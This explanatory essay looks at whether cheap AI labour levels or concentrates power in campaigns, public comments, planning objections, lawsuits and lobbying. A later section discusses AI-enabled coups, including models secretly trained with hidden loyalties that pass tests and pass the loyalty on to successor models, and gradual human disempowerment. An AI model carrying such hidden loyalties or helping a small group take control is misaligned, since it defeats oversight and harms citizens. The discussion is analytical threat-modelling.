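Overall, 37 percent of the AI users win, compared with 70 percent of the others, but only because most users are challengers, who usually lose. In this example, comparing challengers with challengers removes the false impression that AI hurts candidates' chances. In real elections, the challengers who use AI may also be more energetic, more desperate or better connected than other challengers, and researchers can't measure all of these differences.

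Petrova and colleagues' method for studying Twitter avoids some of these difficulties by comparing each politician with the same politician a few weeks earlier. Researchers could use spending reports to find when a campaign first paid for an AI tool, then check whether its small donations rose. But many campaigns start with free tools, which don't appear in spending reports. AI tools also have no equivalent of the regions with few Twitter users, which Petrova and colleagues used to separate the effect of having an account from a general rise in a campaign's fortunes.

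A randomised trial would be more convincing. An organisation could offer AI tools and training to campaigns for state legislatures and choose by lottery who gets them. To measure how AI affects the balance between the two sides, it should randomly assign each race to one of four groups, in which help goes to the challenger only, the incumbent only, both or neither. The first two groups would show what each side gains when its opponent gets no help. Comparing the last two would show what happens when both sides have the same tools, which matters most in the long run.

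Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose challengers' vote shares still vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points after researchers allow for each district's partisanship. Detecting a one-point difference between races where both sides get help and races where neither does would then take about 390 races of each kind. The other two groups would be the same size, bringing the total to nearly 1,600. States filled 5,807 legislative seats in the regular elections of 2024. Many of those races had no incumbent running or only one candidate, but one election could still supply enough races to detect a one-point shift. If AI frees a fifth of both budgets, the old spending estimates imply a shift of 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 2,450 races in each group, or 9,800 in total, which is more than one election could supply.

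Some campaigns that the trial didn't help would use AI anyway. If 60 percent of them did, and the offer of help raised that to 90 percent, the trial would change the behaviour of only 30 in every 100 campaigns. The measured effect would be only about a third of the true effect of using AI, and the trial would need roughly eleven times as many races to detect it. The organisers would do better to offer something few small campaigns have, such as an experienced person who sets up the tools and works with the candidate every week.

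Finding an organiser is another problem, because a party does not want to help its opponents. But a party's own training body could run half of the trial. For example, the National Democratic Training Committee could hold a lottery for places on an intensive AI course and compare what Democratic challengers and incumbents gain from it. It could also record doors knocked and small donations received. These should respond to AI more strongly than votes do, and they would show whether candidates used the hours they saved to meet voters or to write more leaflets.

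## Whether cheap letters, comments and filings change official decisions

Many officials, unlike voters, have to deal with what people send them. A US agency that proposes a rule must consider public comments on it, an English council must consider objections to a new building, and a court must rule even on a hopeless lawsuit. People using cheap AI labour can therefore reach these officials without paying for exposure, as campaigns do to reach voters. Whether this changes decisions depends on whether officials respond to the number of messages, the arguments in them or who sent them.

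### What the effort of writing used to show

A legislator who gets 100 letters about a bill learns that 100 people thought it worth the time to write. Suppose that among 10,000 constituents, 100 would spend up to two hours on a letter and another 2,000 would spend up to ten minutes. If a letter takes an hour, only the first 100 write. If a chatbot cuts the time to a minute, all 2,100 write, and the legislator can't tell which 100 letters come from the people who care most.

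A letter was never a very accurate signal of how much its writer cared, because the effort of writing one also depends on skill. A retired lawyer may need ten minutes for a letter that would take a cleaner with little English a whole evening. If the cleaner didn't write, the legislator couldn't tell how much the cleaner cared. Cheap AI reduces this bias, but it also makes a letter much weaker evidence that its writer cares.

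Form letters had already made messages to legislators a weaker signal of public opinion, though an office could group identical emails and treat them as one campaign. AI makes grouping harder because it can word every message differently. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner warn in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that the balance of messages on an issue may now seriously mislead legislators.

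Officials who can no longer tell how much effort a letter took may look at the sender's reputation, ask for proof of identity or give more weight to people they meet. These signs are harder to fake than a letter, but established organisations can provide them more easily than other senders can.

### When submissions rise tenfold

Suppose an agency has 400 staff hours to read responses to a proposed rule. It usually gets 800 responses, so it can spend 30 minutes on each. Of these, 40 come from organisations its staff know. Then AI makes responses so easy to write that the agency gets 8,000, still with 40 from known organisations. The table shows how much reading time each response gets under different policies.

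| Policy | Known organisation | Any other sender |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Equal time for every submission | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Known organisations read in full | 30 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| The same, after identity checks on everyone else | 30 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

The last row assumes that each check takes one minute and the checks remove 5,400 submissions from invented people. Even then, a new tenants' group gets less than a fifth of the time it used to get, although its submission is as good as before, while a known trade association loses nothing. More people take part, but the agency's sensible response to the flood of submissions is compounding, because it favours groups the agency already knows.

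The agency could instead spend half an hour on each of 800 randomly chosen submissions. That would give it a fair picture of what senders think, but only a one in ten chance of reading the only letter that points out a mistake in its data. To be sure of finding such a mistake, it would need some way to look through every submission.

### Letters to legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. Undergraduates wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, to write more. They sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators and randomly varied whether a student or GPT-3 had written each one.

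Legislators' offices replied to AI-written and human-written letters at rates that differed by only 2 percent overall, and not at all on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Far better models now write letters, so offices are unlikely to have become better at telling the two apart.

The experiment measured replies, and an office can answer a letter politely without changing anyone's vote. It also compared GPT-3 with politically engaged students who already wrote well, so it can't show how much AI helps people who write badly. Each office received only five emails, and one that answers five may stop answering when it receives five hundred. The result shows that AI letters could pass as human ones, but it isn't evidence for either levelling or compounding.

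### Comments on proposed rules

US agencies must respond to significant points in public comments, but they don't decide rules by counting the comments. In principle, one good argument from an unknown person therefore matters more than a million messages of simple support or opposition.

The best-known flood of comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to send them. A 19-year-old student who supported the rules used ordinary software to send more than 7.7 million under invented names.

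One student thus produced almost as many comments as a campaign that cost an industry millions of dollars. But the Commission repealed the rules, as its majority had planned, and said it had not relied on comments without substance. In this case, both sides could produce comments cheaply in large numbers, but doing so made little visible difference for either.

A more recent case is harder to read. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected rules meant to shift homes from gas heaters to electric ones, by seven votes to five. The district had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, which its spokesperson called an unusually high number, according to SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*

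A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that those comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the consultant who hired CiviClick has industry ties, but who ultimately paid is unconfirmed. Environmental and health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

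The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had changed sides, so the emails could have been decisive. But board members were hearing the same objections from people they knew. SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, had already warned them in *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that residents would eventually have to replace about 10 million appliances. State legislators from the area also wrote that June, in the Assembly Republican Caucus' *Oppose South Coast Air Quality Management District Proposed Amended Rules* (2025). They thought the latest version of the rules was a step in the right direction, which suggests that the district had made concessions before the vote.

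The rules' supporters used mass appeals too. In *Tell SoCal regulators*, Earthjustice asked readers to send comments and complained that the gas industry was flooding the board with its own and lobbying at public meetings. The opponents also had a utility with direct access to the board. If the industry did pay for the emails, this is a case of compounding, because the emails made an already powerful opponent look popular as well.

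It matters a great deal whether the senders were real, because a resident who reads a message, agrees with it and lets software vary the wording is still expressing an opinion, while someone whose name is used without permission is not. The district could have estimated how many were genuine by phoning 400 randomly chosen senders. If all of them answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, and at ten minutes a call the work would take 67 hours. Even 20,000 genuine comments would represent only about one resident in 850.

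### Planning objections in Britain

Housing developers in England hire consultants to write about traffic, drainage and wildlife, while residents who object have usually written their own letters. Officials can consider only relevant planning matters, so a hundred letters about falling house prices may count for less than one about a dangerous junction.

Objector, a British service launched in late 2025, scans planning applications for grounds on which residents could object. It then produces letters and speeches for £45, or neighbours can share the cost of a £249 option. Co-founder Hannah George says in The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants. Specialist help could cost thousands of pounds, according to Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*.

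Councils' experience of AI-written objections has been mixed at best. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written with AI, about a proposal for homes in the Midlands. They included a 160-page critique, full of errors and irrelevant material, of the developer's 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent a council an entire ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT had drafted a letter about the objector's concerns and, when asked whether there was anything to add, suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of development in the area.

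The accidental log shows why officials can't treat the length of a letter as a sign of local concern. But flood risk is a valid reason to refuse planning permission whether a resident or a chatbot thought of it. An official who rejects the point because AI wrote it might allow homes on land that floods. However, officials need time to check the point, while a resident using AI spends almost no time raising it.

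Delay can help objectors even if their arguments fail. A developer who has borrowed £10 million at 8 percent pays about £67,000 in interest for each extra month. A resident who causes such a delay with a £45 objection gains some bargaining power that used to require a lawyer.

These tools probably narrow the gap in influence between residents and developers, though the known cases are evidence of extra work for councils, not of more refusals. They may widen the gap between residents and people who need homes. Most people who need homes don't know which development they would live in, so they don't write in support of it, with or without AI.

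### Suing without a lawyer

Courts provide much better data than councils or agencies because they record every case and how it ended. A lawsuit is also harder to ignore than a letter, because a defendant who doesn't respond can lose by default and a judge has to deal with the filing however badly it is written.

For two decades, about 11 percent of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share had reached 16.8 percent by fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from people suing without a lawyer. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly.

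The increase was largest in types of case where writing the complaint is the hardest part of starting, such as civil rights, and nearly absent in patent cases and others that need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. A change in a court's fees or staffing should affect both groups, but prisoners generally can't use ChatGPT. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

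AI isn't the only possible cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to federal agencies' retreat from bringing cases for people who couldn't afford lawyers. It also objects that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on legal text. That objection is weaker here because the detector made only one apparent error in 800 older complaints. Financial hardship alone seems unlikely to explain the change, because Zhang and colleagues' figures never exceeded 12.1 percent between 2005 and 2022, a period that included the financial crisis. The agencies' retreat is a stronger alternative explanation. It began in 2025, the year of the largest increase, and affected people outside prison much more than prisoners.

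#### What the new plaintiffs gained

AI has made complaints easier to write, but it has not made individual cases more successful. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. But because many more people sued, the number who settled within that time rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. People who settle usually get something, though some of these settlements may have been small.

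Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the complaints: sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. The comparison covered civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases brought under federal statutes. Complaints with strong signs of AI contained 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest, and their cases were more likely to end before the defendant had answered.

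This doesn't show that AI made the cases worse. People may turn to a chatbot after several lawyers have told them they have no case, and the method is more likely to detect someone who pastes in a chatbot's draft than someone who edits it carefully. Cohen-Sasson found that 79 percent of the AI-style complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70 percent of the others, which suggests that a few habitual litigants did not cause the surge. The new plaintiffs were not mainly poor either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked to have the filing fee waived fell from 42 to 36 percent.

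Invented citations are a particular danger for people without lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up a case. Bloomberg Government reports that a database of rulings on improper AI use recorded 52 in one February, up from two the previous February, and that at least 24 self-represented people in the United States have had to pay penalties. Lawyers make the same mistake, and a law professor quoted in Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) put the number of federal incidents involving them at 1,000 or more.

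#### Who pays for the extra cases

Each case also takes more work. In mid-2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (such as motions, replies, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. With more of these cases as well, the average court had 158 percent more entries from them. Entries per case rose by nearly a quarter even when both sides had lawyers.

Federal courts have so far taken no longer to finish cases than before. But only Congress can add judges, so if the surge continues, courts will have to give each case less attention or make people wait longer. In October 2026, a British Columbia appeal judge warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

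AI-generated lawsuits also cost defendants money. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describes mortgage companies facing suits that contain invented citations and arguments courts have long rejected. Suppose a company's lawyer charges $8,000 to get such a suit dismissed. The company may prefer to settle for $3,000, even if it would almost certainly win. This gives ordinary people bargaining power against large companies, but it rewards weak claims as well as strong ones.

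Federal civil courts are the clearest case so far of AI spreading power, because individuals now bring many more claims and more of them get a settlement. State courts could be different because they hear most debt and eviction cases, in which companies sue individuals. Georgetown Law warns in its response that debt collectors use AI to file in bulk. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that in two California counties, more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits other than debt collection showed signs of AI writing. If AI lets a property company sue 2,000 tenants who used to be too expensive to pursue, a few hundred extra claims by tenants would not offset that.

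### Lobbyists and groups without them

Most professional lobbyists talk to officials before the public comment period, while a proposal is still a draft and officials can change it without embarrassment. AI can help a group without a lobbyist find the proposal and draft an amendment, but it can't tell the group that a committee's chair has privately decided to drop the bill, or get the chair to return a call. It also doesn't solve Olson's free-rider problem, because it gives members no more reason to help.

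AI also saves lobbying firms time on research and drafting, which their staff can spend with officials. If an official has ten half-hour meeting slots a week and well-connected lobbyists ask for more of them, a new group may find it harder to get one.

The market for lawyers suggests that cheap drafting could make access more expensive. Revenue at the largest US law firms rose 13 percent in 2025, although the hours they billed hardly grew. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When AI improves the cheaper alternatives, the clients who care most about price leave. Top firms can then charge more because the clients who remain value their judgment and relationships.

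Suppose a lobbying firm charges all its clients the same monthly fee. Ten of them would pay up to $30,000 for its contacts, and another 20 would pay up to $12,000, mostly for research and drafting. At $12,000 the firm keeps all 30 and earns $360,000 a month, more than the $300,000 it would earn from the ten at $30,000. Then 12 of the smaller clients start doing the work with AI. The firm would now earn only $216,000 at the old fee, so it raises the fee to $30,000. The 12 who left save money, but the other eight small clients can no longer afford the firm's contacts.

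A firm could avoid this by setting a separate fee for each client, as many lobbyists do. The evidence comes from law firms, where much of the shift in work began before generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks. It is still reasonable to expect compounding in lobbying, since lobbyists' earnings already depend partly on who they know.

### When officials use AI to read

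Officials can also use AI to handle the increased volume of comments. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed PlanAI, which summarises responses to public consultations. In a trial on three consultations, it cut the analysis from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025). Five more English planning authorities then tried it and cut their analysis time by around 90 percent, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team.

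With a 90 percent saving in staff time, thirty minutes of work would take three. That would be enough for the agency with 8,000 submissions to treat every sender as it did before submissions increased. Its staff would no longer have to favour organisations they know in order to finish on time. A small group could gain more from this than from AI that writes better letters.

AI may also weigh submissions more evenly than planners, who are more influenced by the ones they read last, as PlanAI's developers note in University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*. But an AI summary can lose an unusual argument by grouping it under a common heading. If 400 people mention traffic and one points out that a map shows a road in the wrong place, the heading "traffic concerns" would describe all 401 submissions accurately but hide the map error, which is the most useful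 point. Professional lobbyists could learn which phrases the software keeps in its summaries and tailor their submissions to it.

A council could test for both problems before relying on such a tool. It could put the same argument into two sets of submissions, under a well-known charity's name in one and a stranger's in the other, and check whether the summaries treat them alike. It could also hide one factual correction among hundreds of similar letters and check whether the software reports it.

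Courts have to be more careful, because their decisions bind people directly. According to Shah and Levy, current guidance bars US federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. AI could still help courts check what companies file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the collector because the defendant didn't respond. About 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed.

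The researchers asked 66 law students to review cases of this kind with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. On the legal requirements that took the most searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so results in a busy court could differ. If a court used such a tool, the tool would help defendants who had sent the court nothing, including some who never knew that a collector had sued them.

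## Whether far more capable AI would put power in very few hands

Voters and planners can reject what a chatbot writes, but some researchers worry that far more capable AI could leave hardly anyone able to refuse the people in charge. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a handful of people could end up making every important decision. The organisation ranks this among the world's most pressing problems. Power is already very unequal, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

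Rulers have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak an order, workers can strike, and taxpayers can stop paying. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have also had to keep the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them. If AI systems loyal to the ruler did these people's work, this check on the ruler's power would disappear, even with every law and public office unchanged.

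Suppose everyone who learns of an illegal plan has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. A plan that needs 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten people has about a 90 percent chance. The true figures would differ because real people watch what others do before they act. Still, large undertakings require many people's consent. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business.

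The argument depends on AI that can do most kinds of work, including physical work, with very few people supervising it. In a survey taken before AI's recent advances, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They did not expect a 50 percent chance of every occupation being fully automated until 2116. The 69-year gap may exist because they expected employers to adopt AI slowly, or just because the two questions were worded differently.

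### Seizing power without many helpers

A small group could use AI to take over a government by force. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of a military's AI systems. A head of state could order developers to train the systems to obey the officeholder instead of the law. A developer could secretly make them loyal to itself. Or a company or country with much better hackers could break into many systems at once.

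A secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next. Suppose a company's chief executive has a model trained to favour the executive's interests. The company uses that model to help build its successor, and the model passes the loyalty on. An army then buys the successor to control its drones. The successor passes every test because it behaves normally until the executive needs it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours calls these examples basic and easy to detect. Better AI may also help auditors find hidden objectives.

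For a coup of this kind to succeed, the army must already rely on AI that can use force with little human help. The plotters must control enough of these systems without tests revealing it. Soldiers, courts and foreign governments that oppose the coup must be unable to reverse it. Armies have good reason to be careful with such weapons, but fear of a rival could lead them to deploy AI before testing it properly.

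Some coups have needed very few people even without AI. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. They succeeded because other units stood aside out of fear, confusion or a belief that the plotters had already won. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where a plotter has to expect most officers and officials to refuse. Drones that all take orders from one person would act together, without the uncertainty soldiers face about which side others will join. AI would therefore remove the most protection from countries that now seem safest.

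States' control of armies and police makes a coup by an AI company much harder. The company's data centres are at known addresses and depend on the electricity grid, so a government that found out in time could cut the power or send soldiers. The company would have to control the state's weapons or act so secretly that nobody tried to stop it. A president who wants to stay in office illegally starts in a better position, because the army already takes the president's orders and the only obstacle is that its members might refuse.

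80,000 Hours also considers a more speculative possibility, in which a developer's AI is so much better at strategy and persuasion that it gets officials to hand over power. The persuasion experiments offer little support for this, since the chatbots' lead over expert humans was small and most of the effect faded within months. Much more capable AI might do better, but officials have far more to lose by giving up power than survey participants do by changing an answer.

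Even a successful coup would usually give the plotters only one country. To reach extreme power concentration, they would have to dominate or outlast other countries. They would also have to trust the AI. If they suspected it might pursue its own goals, they might not want to depend on it for their safety.

### When a government no longer needs its citizens' work

Citizens could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep governments on their side by voting and protesting, and also by doing work that the government needs. The role of work is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

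Suppose a government spends $1,000 on a child's education and this raises the child's lifetime earnings by $3,000. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the government gets $1,050 back, so it has a financial reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children. If AI does most skilled work and the same education raises earnings by only $500, the government gets back $175. Parents can still demand schools, but they then have to rely on votes or protest alone.

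Kulveit and colleagues describe similar changes in policing and law. A government that wants to stay in power can't do too much harm to the families its soldiers and police come from, but automated forces would remove this limit. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for citizens to challenge without help from AI. Each step could seem sensible to officials, since AI would cut costs and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals.

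Losing influence in one area could also make it harder for people to resist losing it in another. Suppose voters want a tax on automation to protect their wages, and companies that have replaced workers spend part of the savings on lobbying against it. If the companies win, they replace more workers and have more to spend on lobbying next time. Elections could continue throughout, and people could even become richer while losing influence.

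Far more capable AI would put power in very few hands only if AI and robots did nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people, most of the profits went to a few owners, and governments depended on those profits for revenue. Citizens would also have to fail to secure a lasting share while they still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider danger, in which nobody directs the AI systems and humans as a whole lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. A recession, a war or a ban on data centres could stop the process halfway.

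#### What oil states show

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future AI economy with countries whose governments already live mostly on income that requires little work from their citizens. Ordinary people tend to do worse in countries rich in oil or minerals than in countries with varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI could have the same effect in rich democracies, because it would let companies and governments earn money without investing in people.

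Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's president kept most of the money within a small circle, and the country's child death rate was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to threats against the ruler, since a ruler who fears revolt has reason to share the money.

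Democracy seems to help as well. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided this. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. It put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

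Norway's success is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen under full automation. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, so Norway still needs productive taxpayers. It also needs teachers, officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could do all of these people's jobs and wouldn't run out.

Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people lose power once a government no longer needs their work. Most have stopped working and few could fight in a war, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Their votes may be enough to protect them for now because soldiers, officials and workers would resist a government that cancelled elections. If AI replaced those people, no one would be able to defend pensioners' right to vote. The examples of oil states and pensioners both suggest that citizens should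 secure legal rights to a share of AI's profits while governments still need their work.

### One developer or country far ahead

A single organisation could pull ahead of everyone else if it used its AI to improve its AI research, because better AI would produce better research methods, which would in turn produce better AI. 80,000 Hours argues that the leader could then keep its best models for itself and use them to gain wealth, weapons or political influence.

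Nobody knows how strong this feedback would be. The median respondent in the survey of researchers mentioned above gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress two years after machines reach human level. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback could be weak, in which case no developer could gain and keep a big lead this way.

Even if AI doubled the pace of research, the leading company would not necessarily be more months ahead of its rivals. Suppose two developers each make one unit of progress a month, and the leader is three units ahead. Once a developer reaches a certain level, its AI doubles its pace of research. The leader reaches that level first and makes six units of progress in the three months before its rival gets there. The rival is then six units behind instead of three, but it now also makes two units a month, so it is still three months behind.

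| Speed after AI takes over research | Gap in progress | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 units | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 units | 3 months |
| Ten times as fast | 30 units | 3 months |

If progress became ten times faster, a leader three months ahead would have a lead that used to take two and a half years to build. How much power that gave it would depend largely on what it could do in those three months. It might be able to break into every important computer network, but it could hardly build an army of robots. If progress hit a ceiling, the rival would catch up completely. But if the leader used its head start to buy up most of the chips, or got a government to shut the rival down, its lead would grow beyond three months.

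Outsiders might not notice a growing lead, because companies already use some models they haven't released. As 80,000 Hours points out, the more AI development happens in secret, the harder it is for others to oppose a concentration of power.

Employers worldwide spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of all economic output. A developer with the only AI that could do most of this work might earn trillions of dollars a year before rivals caught up. 80,000 Hours considers whether a country with such an advantage could outgrow the rest of the world.

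Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would have 99 percent after about 18 years. If other countries copied enough of its technology to grow by 20 percent a year, reaching 99 percent would take 52 years. The leading country would have to give up much of its foreign trade to keep its technology from spreading. No country today has anywhere near 60 percent of world output.

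*The Intelligence Curse* takes this kind of runaway lead less seriously than citizens' loss of leverage. Drago and Laine expect AI to improve more gradually, partly because robots and physical experiments take time, and several developers to stay near the front. Competition would prevent one company from dominating the world, but workers could still lose their leverage, because five rival companies could replace a workforce as completely as one could.

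### Which limits on campaigns would still apply

Extra campaigning brings diminishing returns because voters make the decision and have little attention to spare. Much of the work AI might do for a government or large company doesn't depend on persuading anyone, so evidence from elections is a poor guide to it.

| Type of work | Why attention is less of a limit | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
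| Administration, such as tax audits | People have to respond to the office | Legal authority, courts, poor records |
| Production, such as designing and making drones | Machines can use the output without a vote or a debate | Energy, chips, raw materials, factories |
| Coercion, such as surveillance and arrests | The target doesn't have to agree | Weapons, rival forces, people who refuse orders |

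Suppose a president wants to use the tax office to punish critics, and the office can audit 200 of them a year with human inspectors but 10,000 with AI. Voters eventually ignore extra campaign leaflets, but the 10,000th audit hurts its target as much as the first. The courts are the main protection, but if judges can hear only 500 appeals a year, most of the audits will stand for a long time even if every one is unlawful.

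Production has physical limits that cheap labour doesn't remove. A drone company that doubles its number of AI engineers may get better designs, but it won't get twice as much electricity or metal. The returns from adding engineers diminish because other inputs run short, and the owners of those inputs gain. Energy companies, chipmakers and landowners could therefore keep some power even if one developer had the best AI. Control of these inputs would be a complementary asset, like airtime in an election but far more important.

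Surveillance used to take many people. Suppose one officer can keep track of 50 residents. Watching a city of a million would then take 20,000 officers, who might have to watch their own friends and relatives. If AI watches everyone and picks out 1,000 residents a day for a person to check, 20 officers are enough, at 50 residents each. The police still need people to make arrests, at least until machines can do that too.

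Rulers who depend on elections have to win over voters, so the limits found in campaign research would still apply to them. Those limits would matter much less to a ruler who could ignore an election result or jail the opposition.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and coercion comes from an older technology, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police used it. They compiled news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

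Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. In areas with about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter, they signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest and rose much more after it, which suggests police were not just making purchases they had already planned because they expected trouble.

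The researchers also used the weather as a natural experiment. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China, but it doesn't directly affect how much the police want to spend on software. When they considered only the unrest that such weather predicted, the effect on purchases was nearly twice as large.

Facial recognition also appeared to reduce later unrest. Weather that usually made unrest more likely had a smaller effect in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that police use of the technology reduced unrest, rather than some other feature of places that buy a lot of AI.

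In one study, police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and more of the people they did hire worked at desks. This only partly fits the argument that AI reduces rulers' need for human help, because officers still had to question and arrest the people the software helped to identify. The study also can't show whether a smaller force was less likely to refuse an order.

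The government's effort to control protest also helped to build the AI industry that supplied it. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software products, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues stress that China's stability doesn't rest mainly on AI. The government already controlled the police, courts and press, so the study shows how AI can strengthen a state that faces few checks. A democracy with independent courts might limit such purchases, or let citizens find out about them. The study is still stronger evidence of compounding than the research on campaigns, because it covers what happened after governments used the technology as well as who bought it.

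### Slow adoption and institutions that resist

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society much more slowly than its technical progress suggests. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into three stages. The law journal Jotwell illustrates them with legal software: a developer invents a better language model, a company turns it into a useful research tool, and law firms gradually adopt the tool. The last stage can take decades because organisations have to change their rules, training and habits.

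Slow adoption would give legislatures time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are bad at predicting a technology's effects on society. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that continues their essay, noted in 2025 that AI had not been used to manipulate elections as many people had expected, and that few had foreseen the rise of AI companions. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise predictions that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions. Judges, generals and legislators have their own power to protect, and at least some would resist anyone who tried to take it.

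AI adoption has been uneven, though. Most political professionals now use AI every week, while guidance still bars US federal judges from drafting opinions with it. A court that adopts AI slowly keeps its human judgment, but it may struggle to supervise a company or ministry that adopts AI quickly. A developer can use its own AI for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere might not stop one developer from pulling ahead. Slow adoption would still limit how quickly faster research changed the rest of society.

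oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack essay, also objects that gradual effects at the start don't prove that AI will continue to resemble past technologies. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the later effects will be sudden either. People who want to seize power would still have to get AI into armies and ministries, and those institutions are among the slowest to change.

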